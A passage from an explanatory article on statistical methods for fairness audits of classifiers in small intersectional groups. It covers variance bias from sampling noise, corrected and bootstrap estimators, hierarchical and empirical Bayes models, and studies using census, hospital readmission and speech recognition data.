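| Mean deviation | Average distance from the average | 6.7 points |
| Variance | Sum of squared distances from the average, divided by the number of groups minus 1 | 100 squared points |
| Generalized entropy index | A measure from research on economic inequality | 0.005 (with its parameter α set to 2) |

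Microsoft's Fairlearn uses the largest gap and largest ratio, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use the entropy index. At the time of the study, neither Fairlearn nor LiFT reported how uncertain these summaries were. Lum and colleagues found nobody using the variance, but they included it because its bias has an exact formula.

### Why noise inflates the variance

Suppose an audit covers K groups. Let θⱼ be the true rate of group j, and let rⱼ be the observed rate, which differs from it by a chance error eⱼ:

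rⱼ = θⱼ + eⱼ

The distance of a group's observed rate from the average of all the observed rates is then

rⱼ − r̄ = (θⱼ − θ̄) + (eⱼ − ē)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squared true distance, the squared noise and a cross-product. Over repeated samples the cross-product averages to zero, because the errors raise it as often as they lower it. The squared noise is never negative, so it cannot cancel out.

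If σⱼ² is the sampling variance of group j, the squared noise terms have an expected total of Σσⱼ² − Σσⱼ²/K. The subtraction is there because the average error ē moves a little with each group's error. Dividing by K − 1 leaves exactly the average of the σⱼ², so

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

If a classifier is 80 percent accurate in each of 20 groups of 25 people, the true variance across groups is zero. The sampling variance of each group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2/25 = 0.0064, so the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The expected gap between the best and worst of the 20 groups is about 3.7 standard deviations, or 30 points. An auditor might well report that the classifier is about 95 percent accurate for one group and 65 percent for another, even though its true accuracy is 80 percent for both.

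The other summaries have no such simple formula, but Lum and colleagues show by simulation that noise inflates all of them. When they divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, this upward bias grew with the number of groups, which can distort comparisons between attributes. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate for everyone, and an auditor divides the 5,000 people first into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups. The expected gap between the best and worst groups is about 6 points for age and 12 for language. The auditor would conclude that language was the bigger problem, although neither attribute affects accuracy. When groups differ in size, the number of groups is a less reliable guide to the bias, because an attribute with a few very small groups can have a larger bias than one with many groups of moderate size.

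With equal treatment and equal noise, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is more than twice the expected gap between two. Recent audits still have to allow for this effect. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on six combinations of race and gender, includes an "arity correction" for the number of groups that enter a statistic, and its primary measure compares two groups at a time.

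### The corrected estimator

Since the bias in the variance is known, an auditor can subtract an estimate of it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of rⱼ(1 − rⱼ)/nⱼ

If the 20 groups of 25 had an observed standard deviation of 10 points, the observed variance would be 100 squared points. Subtracting the sampling variance of 64 leaves 36, so the estimated true standard deviation is 6 points. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers later used it to measure how much results vary between studies.

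If the observed variance is smaller than the average sampling variance, the result is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing negative results with zero, which introduces some bias of its own. With 20 equally accurate groups of 25, slightly more than half of all samples would give zero and the rest would give a positive number, so the average would be about 8 squared points. Some bias is unavoidable because no classical estimator of a between-group variance can be both unbiased and never negative, as Gelman (2006) points out in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*.

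### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

An auditor also needs an interval around the corrected variance, and a common way to get one is the bootstrap. The auditor draws 25 people with replacement from the 25 in each group, so some people may appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor repeats this hundreds of times, computes the variance each time, and uses the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

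The difficulty is that the original sample already contains noise, and resampling adds more. The observed accuracy of a group varies around its true accuracy, and the accuracy in a bootstrap sample varies around the observed accuracy. For a group of n people with true rate p, the total sampling variance of a bootstrapped rate is

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

For the groups of 25, this is about 125 squared points, nearly twice the original 64. Subtracting only 64 leaves about 61, so the bootstrap results centre on a standard deviation of nearly 8 points even though all the groups are equally accurate. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues subtracts the full larger amount from each bootstrap result, using the bootstrapped rate in place of p.

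To test it, they simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups, which had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90. In half of the scenarios, the classifier was 80 percent accurate in every group. In the others, its accuracy ranged evenly from 10 to 90 percent across groups, a true standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. The table shows how often, in 1,000 repetitions, a 95 percent interval contained the true variance.

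| Group sizes | True accuracy | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The uncorrected intervals missed the true variance too often, even when the real differences between groups were very large. With equal group sizes and unequal accuracy, sampling noise adds only about 7 percent to the true variance, but the intervals are narrow enough for that to matter, and the bootstrap counts the noise twice. The double-corrected intervals contained the true variance close to 95 percent of the time in these scenarios. They contained it more than 95 percent of the time when the groups were equally accurate, because the true variance was then zero, the lowest value the estimator can take, and an interval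 could miss it only by being too high.

### The income classifier

Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on 70 percent of the Adult data and audited it on the remaining 30 percent, about 14,650 people. The classifier used all 14 features and was right 87.3 percent of the time. They compared 5 racial groups, 8 age groups and the 40 combinations of the two.

The groups varied widely in size. White people made up 86 percent of the test data, and American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9 percent, or about 130 people. The largest age group, 26 to 35, made up 27 percent, and the smallest, people over 85, made up 0.1 percent, or about 15 people.

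The correction mattered most for the true positive rate, the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the classifier identified as such. The uncorrected intervals for its variance lay above zero for both race and age, which would suggest a statistically significant disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Lum and colleagues concluded that the disparities were much lower than they had appeared and that there might be none.

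The true positive rate is especially noisy because it depends only on the high earners. Suppose that 4 of the 15 people over 85 earned more than $50,000, and that the classifier's underlying true positive rate for such people was 60 percent. The sampling variance of the measured rate would be 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06. This group alone would add 0.06/8 = 0.0075 to the observed variance across eight age groups, enough to produce an apparent standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

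The original finding of significance was not very informative, because an observed variance is positive unless every group has exactly the same rate, so an uncorrected bootstrap interval will almost always exclude zero. But the corrected result isn't evidence that the classifier treats the groups equally. An interval that includes zero can also include disparities large enough to matter, and some groups have so few people that it is hard to tell whether such disparities exist.

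The correction is also least reliable for the smallest groups, where it matters most in an intersectional audit. Many of the combinations of race and ten-year age band in Adult contain only one person. The observed rate for a single person is either 0 or 100 percent, so rⱼ(1 − rⱼ) is zero and the estimator subtracts nothing for the noisiest groups. The bootstrap also estimates zero noise for these groups, since resampling one person always returns that person. In a group of 10, the formula underestimates the sampling variance by 10 percent on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would fix that, but no formula can estimate the noise in a group of one from that group alone. The simulations did not test groups of one, since their smallest group had 10 members. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small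 samples.

### Estimating the same variance with a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model relies on the same relationship between true differences and noise. If both are roughly normal around a typical rate μ, then

rⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ² + σⱼ²)

The model calculates how probable the observed rates would be for each possible value of τ, instead of subtracting an average of the σⱼ² from the observed variance. MAIHDA, the method from social epidemiology, uses the same τ² to calculate how much of the total variation lies between groups.

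One advantage of the hierarchical model is that it accounts for each group's size. In the estimator of Lum and colleagues, the handful of high earners over 85 count as much as the thousands of people in the largest age group. In the hierarchical model, the small group has a large σⱼ², so almost any observed rate would be unsurprising and the group has little influence on τ. A model that uses the binomial counts directly can also include groups of one, because it calculates their noise from a rate informed by all the groups.

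The corrected estimator often returns exactly zero, but a hierarchical model with an ordinary continuous prior never does, because its posterior distribution covers a range of positive values. Checking whether the model's interval for τ excludes zero is therefore the wrong test. The probability that τ is below some tolerable level, such as 2 percentage points, is more useful.

Gelman notes that data can never completely rule out a τ of zero, because groups with identical true rates will still have different observed rates. The strength of the evidence against zero depends on the number of groups. If the observed standard deviation is 10 points and the sampling error in each group is 8 points, the best-fitting τ is 6. With 100 groups, the data would be only 0.3 percent as probable under a τ of zero as under a τ of 6. That figure rises to 33 percent with 20 groups and 84 percent with 4. Four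 groups also provide only weak evidence against large values, since the data would still be about a third as probable under a τ of 20 as under a τ of 6. Adding more people to each group would reduce the sampling error, but there would still be only four true rates from which to estimate their spread.

### How much the prior matters

With few groups, the posterior distribution of τ depends heavily on the prior. Two common choices are the half-normal, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, and the half-Cauchy, which has a similar shape but a much longer tail. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) compares them in medical meta-analyses, where the groups are studies. If both priors have a median of 1, there is a 5 percent probability that τ is above 2.91 under the half-normal and above 12.7 under the half-Cauchy.

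On the log-odds scale, which most audits would use, values that high are unrealistic. For a classifier with a typical accuracy of 80 percent, a τ of 0.5 means 95 percent of groups have accuracies between 60 and 91 percent. With a τ of 1, the range is 36 to 97 percent. With a τ of 4, many groups would have accuracies close to 0 or 100 percent.

Röver and colleagues reanalysed four studies of whether exercise shortens respiratory infections. τ is how much the true effect varies between studies, in days. The last row uses a prior that gives equal weight to every positive value of τ.

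| Prior for τ | Prior median | Posterior median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0 to 0.47 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0 to 0.87 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0 to 1.47 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0 to 1.08 |
| Exponential | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0 to 1.05 |
| Uniform | – | 0.86 | 0 to 4.60 |

The half-normal, half-Cauchy and exponential priors with a median of 0.34 give similar answers. The half-Cauchy gives a lower estimate than the half-normal because it puts more probability close to zero, though its longer tail raises the upper limit. Changing the scale makes more difference. The estimate of τ triples from the smallest half-normal scale to the largest, and with the two smaller scales it stays close to the prior median, because the four studies contain little information about τ.

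Cochran's estimator has the same problem. For the same four studies, the observed variance is 1.33 and the average sampling variance is 1.05, so the estimate of τ is the square root of 0.28, or 0.53 days. This is in the middle of the range in the table, and without an interval it looks more certain than it is.

Statisticians have changed their minds about which prior to recommend. In 2006, Gelman suggested a uniform prior for five or more groups and a half-Cauchy for fewer. One of his examples was a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test scored from 200 to 800. With data from eight schools, the uniform prior gave sensible results. With only three of the schools, it left a long tail of implausibly high values for τ, and a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of that tail. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale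 Parameter*, argued that the half-Cauchy should be the default whenever a model needs a proper prior. But by 2018, the preference on Gelman's blog had moved to a half-normal with a scale of 1 (*How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*).

In an audit of race and gender with four groups, the choice of scale could determine whether the reported disparity looks small or large. Röver and colleagues recommend choosing the prior in advance and justifying the range of values it allows, and they warn that reporting many alternative analyses can lead to inconsistent conclusions. Choosing it in advance seems especially important when the auditor or the client has an interest in the result. With 40 or more groups of reasonable size, the choice of scale usually matters much less.

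### Comparing the variance with perfect fairness

*Intersectional Fairness* (Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama, 2023) uses the same formula for sampling variance but divides by it instead of subtracting it. It calls the approach "fractal" because it examines groups at every level of detail. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 groups at the lowest level, where all four attributes define each group, and 81 across all levels, including the whole population. If the classifier is perfectly fair and the groups at each level are equal in size, the variance of the observed selection rates halves with each step up, because each group is twice as large as those one level down. A departure from that pattern suggests bias.

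VarRatio is the observed variance on a level divided by the variance expected under perfect fairness, so a value near 1 indicates no detectable bias. In a test on artificial data with 1,024 groups and 100 people sampled from each, VarRatio was 0.98 when every group had a selection rate of 50 percent. Raising the rate by 10 percentage points in 100 groups and lowering it by 10 points in another 100 gave a VarRatio of 1.73. Changing the rates by 40 points instead gave 13.34.

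VarRatio depends on group size as well as on bias. In the example with the 10-point change, the true standard deviation across groups, τ, is about 4.4 points. With 1,000 people per group instead of 100, τ would stay the same and the classifier would be no less fair, but the expected noise would be ten times smaller and VarRatio would be nearly 9. VarRatio is therefore better suited to detecting bias than to measuring it.

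Filippi and colleagues also applied the method to the recorded incomes in Adult, rather than to a classifier's predictions. They reduced sex, race, age and marital status to two categories each, which left at least 228 people in every group, and repeatedly sampled 100 from each. The variance was far higher than expected under perfect fairness. This shows that high incomes were unequally distributed in the census data. However, merging all the non-white groups removed the small groups that make an intersectional audit difficult.

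*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* adjusts for noise in each group separately. Its measure treats a group's disparity as zero if the confidence interval includes zero, and otherwise counts only the part that noise cannot plausibly explain. This limits false alarms but can miss moderate differences spread over many small groups. For example, if 20 groups of 25 people had true accuracies with a standard deviation of 6 points around 80 percent, each group's interval would extend about 16 points either way. Only about two groups would be far enough from the average to count.

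## Hospital readmission predictions for diabetes patients

Auditors usually cannot check their error-rate estimates for small groups, because nobody knows the true rates. They can, however, test estimation methods by treating the rates in a very large dataset as the truth and seeing how well each method recovers them from a small sample. Several research teams have done this with the same American hospital records, so hierarchical models can be compared with the methods most similar to them.

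### The task

Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) assembled the records for *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, a study of hospital diabetes care. The records cover 101,766 stays by patients with a diabetes diagnosis at 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. Each stay lasted 1 to 14 days. The recorded outcomes include whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days.

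In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) imagined a hospital that uses a classifier to choose patients for extra care after discharge. They trained a logistic regression on a quarter of the data to predict 30-day readmission, and set its threshold to refer the 20 percent of patients with the highest scores. They used the remaining 73,988 stays as the ground truth and drew samples of 5,000 from them to audit the classifier.

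Four racial categories, four age bands and two genders give 32 intersectional groups. A sample of 5,000 included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight groups had fewer than 10 members, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

The audit covered the selection rate, accuracy, false positive rate, false negative rate, positive predictive value and area under the curve (AUC). The positive predictive value is the share of referred patients who return to hospital. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who returns has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

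The false negative rate is calculated only from patients who are readmitted. In Strack and colleagues' final dataset, 9.2 percent were readmitted within 30 days. At that rate, a group of 25 would include two or three such patients. There would be a 56 percent chance that none of the six Hispanic women over 80 were readmitted, which would leave that group with no observed false negative rate.

### Modelling the scores

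Many classifiers calculate a score for each person and then compare it with a threshold. An auditor who looks only at the final decisions loses information, because a patient just below the threshold and a patient far below it both count as "not referred". Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, model the scores instead. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an evaluation model, which describes how the score S depends on the true outcome y, the person's group a and covariates x, such as earlier hospital visits. A common choice is a normal distribution:

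   S ~ Normal(μ(a, x, y), σ²(a, x, y))

2. Fit the model to everybody's scores at once, and draw samples from the posterior distribution.
3. Check the fit on held-out data, using a smoothed histogram of each group's scores as the benchmark. If the histogram predicts the held-out scores better than the model does, revise the model or go back to the raw rates.
4. Simulate scores for everyone from the posterior draws, and compute the metrics from the simulated scores as if they were real.
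5. Repeat the calculation on bootstrap samples to obtain intervals. Refitting a hierarchical model a hundred times is slow, so the paper also offers a shortcut that reweights the original posterior draws.

For example, suppose the scores in one group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. They average −2.4 for patients who do not return and −2.1 for those who do, and the hospital refers anyone above −1.9. The false positive rate is then 16 percent, the false negative rate is 66 percent and the AUC is 0.66. The auditor can calculate all three even if only two patients in the group returned, because the model also uses data from the other groups to estimate the averages.

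But the form of the model limits the disparities it can detect. Suppose another group's scores are 0.3 higher, whatever the outcome. Its false positive rate rises to 34 percent and its false negative rate falls to 42 percent, but its AUC is still 0.66, because the gap between the scores of patients who are readmitted and those who aren't is unchanged. An evaluation model that simply adds up the effects of race, gender, age and outcome, with the same standard deviation for everyone, will therefore give every group the same AUC, however much the true AUCs differ.

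Miller and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated population of five million, modelled on an American health survey, with six kinds of artificial risk score. For every kind of score, at least one evaluation model was more accurate than the raw rates in samples of 10,000 people, and the improvement was largest for small groups. When the scores contained strong interactions, however, an additive model estimated the AUC much less accurately than the raw data did, and the fit check correctly identified the problem. When there were no interactions, the same additive model did better than one that included every pairwise combination.

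They then used the hospital records with a different classifier and a different outcome, whether the patient ever returned with a diabetes-related problem. Over ten samples of 5,000 patients, the model-based estimates were again often more accurate, particularly in small groups. The intervals were less successful. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, and the table shows how often the intervals actually did, which is called their coverage.

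| Method | AUC | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 95% | 58% | 53% |
| Additive, no clinical covariates | 22% | 18% | 54% |
| Additive, with clinical covariates | 87% | 53% | 72% |
| Pairwise interactions, with clinical covariates | 89% | 52% | 71% |
| Hierarchical, with clinical covariates | 86% | 49% | 69% |

The 22 percent comes from a model that assumes equal AUCs, so its intervals were narrow and missed most of the groups' true values. Miller and colleagues call their method slightly overconfident, which is reasonable for the AUC once the model includes clinical covariates. For the false positive rate, about half of the intervals missed the true value, but intervals from the raw data did little better. A probable reason is that the bootstrap estimates zero noise for a small group with no false positives, as it does for a group of one.

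### Modelling the metric

Herlihy and colleagues model the metric itself. In their structured regression, the raw rate Z of group a is its true rate plus noise, and the true rate is a weighted sum of the group's features φ:

Zₐ = μₐ + εₐ

μₐ = θ₀ + θ · φₐ

The features include 10 indicators for the separate values of race, age and gender, and 32 more that each identify a single intersectional group. Another seven describe the group's patients, such as their average number of hospital stays in the previous year. With 49 features and only 32 raw rates, an ordinary regression could reproduce every raw rate exactly and nothing would be gained. Structured regression therefore uses the lasso, which penalises large coefficients. It chooses the θ that minimises

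Σₐ (θ₀ + θ · φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where σₐ² is the sampling variance of the group's rate. If λ is zero, the estimates are the raw rates. If λ is very large, every group receives the same weighted average. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest.

The penalty pools small groups more than large ones. With the other coefficients held fixed, the coefficient for a group's own indicator is zero unless the group's raw rate differs from the prediction of the other features by more than λσₐ²/2. Suppose this threshold is 20 percentage points for a group of 10. If the group's raw rate is 15 points above the prediction, the lasso removes the difference. For a group of 1,000, the threshold is 0.2 points, and the same difference shrinks to 14.8. A hierarchical model with normally distributed interactions would reduce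 each difference by some proportion, but never to zero.

The method also needs each group's sampling variance. Since the bootstrap is unreliable in tiny groups, Herlihy and colleagues assume that σₐ² = σ²/nₐ, with a single σ² estimated mostly from the large groups. In their tests, this pooled variance also gave intervals around the raw rates close to the correct coverage, while estimating each group's variance from its own data gave too little coverage.

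### James-Stein and empirical Bayes

The study included two older methods that need no features at all. In 1961 James and Stein showed that, for three or more normally distributed averages, moving them toward a fixed value lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues used, with K groups and an overall rate of μ̂₀, the estimate is

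μ̂₀ + c (Zₐ − μ̂₀)

c = max(0, 1 − (K − 3)σ² / Σ_b n_b (Z_b − μ̂₀)²)

The sum in the denominator measures how far the raw rates are from the overall rate. If the raw rates differ by no more than noise would produce, c is close to zero and the pooling is nearly complete. But c is the same for every group, so the rate for a group of 1,000 moves by the same proportion as the rate for a group of 6.

Empirical Bayes uses the partial pooling weight of the simplest hierarchical model:

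μ̂ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/nₐ)] (Zₐ − μ̂)

It differs from a full Bayesian analysis in using a single estimate of τ² instead of a prior and a posterior distribution. With n people in total, that estimate is

τ̂² = max(0, [Σₐ nₐ (Zₐ − μ̂₀)² − (K − 1)σ²] / [n − Σₐ nₐ²/n])

Like the corrected variance of Lum and colleagues, this estimator subtracts the expected noise from the observed variation, but it gives large groups more influence. The centre μ̂ is a weighted average of the raw rates, with less weight on noisier groups.

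Suppose the overall selection rate is 20 percent, c is one half and τ is 3 percentage points. A group of 6 with a raw rate of 50 percent gets an estimate of 35 percent from James-Stein and 21 percent from empirical Bayes. A group of 1,000 with a raw rate of 24 percent gets 22 percent from James-Stein and 23.4 percent from empirical Bayes. James-Stein moves both raw rates halfway to the overall rate, which is too little for the group of 6 and too much for the group of 1,000.

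### How accurate the estimates were

Herlihy and colleagues measured the average distance between estimated and true rates over 20 samples. Structured regression, James-Stein and empirical Bayes were all far more accurate than the raw rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three methods were similarly accurate, though structured regression tended to be best in small groups and empirical Bayes was marginally best in large ones. All three were also more accurate than model-based metrics.

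For model-based metrics, Herlihy and colleagues used the separate indicators for race, age and gender but no combinations of them, and they do not mention running the method's fit check. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when an auditor picks a plausible evaluation model and relies on it, rather than how well the full procedure works.

The ranking of the other methods may not be stable either. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, a paper that shares two authors with the structured regression study, used the same hospital records for another prediction task, this time with 36 groups. Their method gives each attribute its own normally distributed effects and adds a separate effect for each intersectional group, much as Foulds and colleagues do. For sex s and age a, the rate of a group is

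μ = τ₀ζ + τ_sex ζₛ + τ_age ζₐ + τ_both ζₛₐ

where each ζ is a draw from a standard normal distribution and the τs set the sizes of the effects. SureMap chooses the τs to minimise an estimate of its own squared error. On the hospital data it was significantly more accurate than both structured regression and James-Stein, with the largest gains in small groups. On a speech recognition dataset it did about as well as James-Stein.

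Khodak and colleagues also used census data to test which parts of the model improved the estimates. Most of the improvement came from pooling toward the overall rate and from the effects of single attributes. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse when the method had data from only one source. This is good evidence for pooling toward the additive prediction, at least when interactions are small.

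### How much the intervals can be trusted

Pooling makes groups look more alike, and Khodak and colleagues warn that this can lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. An auditor therefore needs a reliable interval around each estimate. The ordinary bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow for structured regression, because it does not account for the bias that the penalty introduces. Herlihy and colleagues instead used a version that refits the model with a lighter penalty before resampling.

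The resulting intervals had close to the correct coverage on the hospital data and were up to 20 percent narrower than those around the raw rates. Model-based metrics had the narrowest intervals, but these contained the true value much less often than they should have.

Sample size may be part of the explanation. Structured regression includes the raw rates as a special case, so its estimates approach the true rates once every group is large. But if an evaluation model leaves out a real interaction, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The narrow intervals then give an auditor false confidence, even where pooling has made the estimates more accurate than the raw rates.

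The good coverage of structured regression is an average over all the groups. With 32 groups, the average could be about 95 percent even if the intervals for one group never contained the true value, as long as those for the other 31 contained it 98 percent of the time. That one group could be the one that the classifier treats worst.

Empirical Bayes has this weakness too. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to build intervals for it or for James-Stein, but *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) had examined the obvious candidate, an interval taken directly from the normal model. If the true rates do not follow a normal distribution, such a 95 percent interval can have coverage as low as 74 percent, even averaged over all the groups.

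For example, suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 20 percent in each of 31 groups and 40 percent in a group of 25 people. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true rates, about 3.5 points. The sampling error for the group of 25 is about 8 points, so its raw rate gets a weight of 16 percent. If the raw rate is exactly 40 percent, the estimate is 23 percent and the interval runs from 17 to 30. The interval can never contain the true rate, because it would end just below 40 percent even if the classifier were wrong about all 25 people.

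Armstrong and colleagues widen the intervals to allow for such cases. The wider intervals guarantee the stated coverage on average across groups, even without a normal distribution, but not for any particular group. They argue that this fits the purpose of pooling, which already allows worse estimates for some groups in exchange for better ones overall. This trade-off is harder to defend in a fairness audit, where the unusual group may be the reason for the audit.

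### Testing for additive and interaction effects

Estimates for 32 groups do not show why the groups differ, so Herlihy and colleagues used goodness-of-fit tests, which compare a simple regression with one that has extra features. A small p-value means the extra features improve the fit more than chance usually would. These regressions leave out the 32 group indicators, which would fit the raw rates perfectly.

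The table gives the p-values for one sample of the hospital data. The seven clinical features describe a group's patients, and the attributes are race, age and gender.

| Metric | Clinical features alone | Attributes alone | Attributes added to clinical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| False positive rate | 0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Accuracy | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.005 |
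| False negative rate | 0.093 | 0.473 | 0.735 |
| AUC | 0.281 | 0.438 | 0.726 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.316 | 0.493 | 0.470 |

The selection rate, false positive rate and accuracy all varied with race, age and gender, and differences in patients' medical histories did not fully explain the variation. A further test found no evidence of interactions between these attributes and the true outcome for any metric. The table of results does not include a test of interactions among race, age and gender, so it does not show whether the disparities were additive.

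No test found a significant difference in the false negative rate. Herlihy and colleagues stress that the samples were too small for a conclusion and that this is not "definitive evidence of equal performance across groups". A rough calculation supports them. If 9.2 percent of 5,000 patients are readmitted, the rate must be estimated from about 230 women and 230 men. With a false negative rate near 65 percent, the gap between women and men would have to be at least 12 percentage points for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For two intersectional groups with 25 readmitted patients each, the gap would have to be about 38 points, and most of the groups had far fewer readmitted patients than that.

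Some recent audits build in this caution. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports how large a disparity the audit could have detected. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) treats a comparison as inconclusive if it had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a disparity of a chosen size.

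Herlihy and colleagues tested for interactions between race and age in simulations where they knew the answer. They kept the real patients but replaced the classifier's output with artificial values. When only white patients in one middle age band had lower values, the test correctly found an interaction (p = 0.002). When race and age had separate effects that added up, it correctly found none (p = 0.089). But it also detected a strong interaction (p < 0.001) when the values depended only on the patients' number of diagnoses. One possible reason is that the regression used each group's average number of diagnoses in the sample, which differs by chance from the true average that generated the data. The interaction terms may have picked up this difference.

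### Speech recognition

Structured regression also works for systems that produce no score, such as speech recognition systems. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems on recorded interviews and counted the errors per 100 words of speech. The average was 41 for Black men, 30 for Black women, 21 for white men and 17 for white women. The gap between men and women is 11 errors among Black speakers and 4 among white speakers, which looks like an interaction between race and gender. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the 4,282 audio clips as independent, the interaction was significant (p < 0.001). But the clips came from only 105 people, and a system that makes many errors on one clip is likely to do so on others from the same speaker. After averaging the clips for each speaker, they found clear effects of race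 and of gender but no significant interaction. They concluded that the data supported additive harms but did not show whether there was also an interaction.

A hierarchical model is an alternative to averaging in which each speaker has their own error rate, drawn from a shared distribution. In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) simulated two groups of 100 speakers with no true difference between the groups. When speakers varied widely, an analysis that did not account for this variation produced a significant gap in 42.6 percent of the simulations, compared with 5.2 percent for the hierarchical model. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, found the same problem when testing an audio language model on 40 real speakers. When the regression left out speaker effects, the estimated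 error rate was 28 percent lower for men than for women, with an interval of 21 to 34 percent lower. When it included them, the estimate was 22 percent lower, and the interval ran from 40 percent lower to 1 percent higher.

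## Audits in which true labels are scarce or disputed

Calculating error rates requires true outcomes, which auditors call labels. Hospital records show who came back within 30 days, so the audits of readmission predictions had a label for every patient. In other settings, people must assign labels by hand. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, note that labelling a single discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several clinicians. An auditor may then have thousands of classifier scores but only a few dozen labels. A hierarchical model can extract much information from those few labels if the scores are close to true probabilities, but it helps much less when people disagree about the correct label.

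### Estimating accuracy from scores

In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated a classifier that finds 95 percent of the positive cases in one group and 90 percent in another. The smaller group made up 20 percent of the data, and 20 percent of each group were positive. An auditor would need at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95 percent chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point.

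Their method reduces this number by also using the scores of people without labels. A classifier is calibrated if its scores equal the true probabilities, so that 90 percent of people with a score of 0.9 are positive. If a calibrated classifier labels everyone with a score of 0.5 or more as positive, an auditor can estimate its accuracy without labels. For three people with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the decisions have a 90, 60 and 70 percent chance of being right, so the expected accuracy is 73 percent.

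Many classifiers are not calibrated, and the size of the problem can differ between groups. Ji and colleagues therefore use the labelled cases to fit a curve for each group that converts scores into probabilities. For a person in group j with score s,

log odds of a positive label = cⱼ + aⱼ log s − bⱼ log(1 − s)

If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the curve leaves the score unchanged. If c is −1 instead, a score of 0.8 means a 60 percent chance of a positive label. If the first curve held for women and the second for men, a score of 0.8 would overstate men's chance of a positive label by 20 points.

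Ten or twenty labels are too few to fit three parameters for every group separately, so the model draws them from shared distributions:

log aⱼ ~ Normal(μ_a, σ_a²)

log bⱼ ~ Normal(μ_b, σ_b²)

cⱼ ~ Normal(μ_c, σ_c²)

The three σs have the same role as τ in the simplest hierarchical model, so a group with few labels gets a curve close to the shared one. The priors are centred on a calibrated classifier.

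### From latent labels to the fairness gap

The labels of the remaining people are latent, which means that they are part of the model although the auditor has not observed them. Each draw from the posterior produces one value for the gap between two groups:

1. Draw a calibration curve for each group.
2. For each unlabelled person i, use the curve to calculate the probability zᵢ that the classifier's decision is right.
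3. Estimate the accuracy of each group as

   θⱼ = (correct decisions among labelled members + sum of zᵢ over unlabelled members) / all members

4. Subtract one group's accuracy from the other's.

Suppose a group has 10 labelled members, of whom the classifier gets 8 right, and 990 unlabelled members with an average z of 0.84. The classifier's accuracy for the group in that draw is (8 + 831.6)/1,000, or 84 percent. The labelled members are only 1 percent of the group, so they affect the result mainly through the curve. Other metrics work similarly. For the false negative rate, the auditor adds up the probabilities of a positive label among people the classifier did not flag, and divides by the same sum over everyone.

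Ji and colleagues used 800 draws to form a posterior distribution for the gap in accuracy between two groups. With 20 labels from the Adult census data, they found a 99 percent probability that a small neural network was more accurate for women than for men. With 20 labels from a Portuguese bank's marketing records, they found an 87 percent probability that its accuracy for two age groups differed by less than 2 percentage points.

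### Results with ten labels

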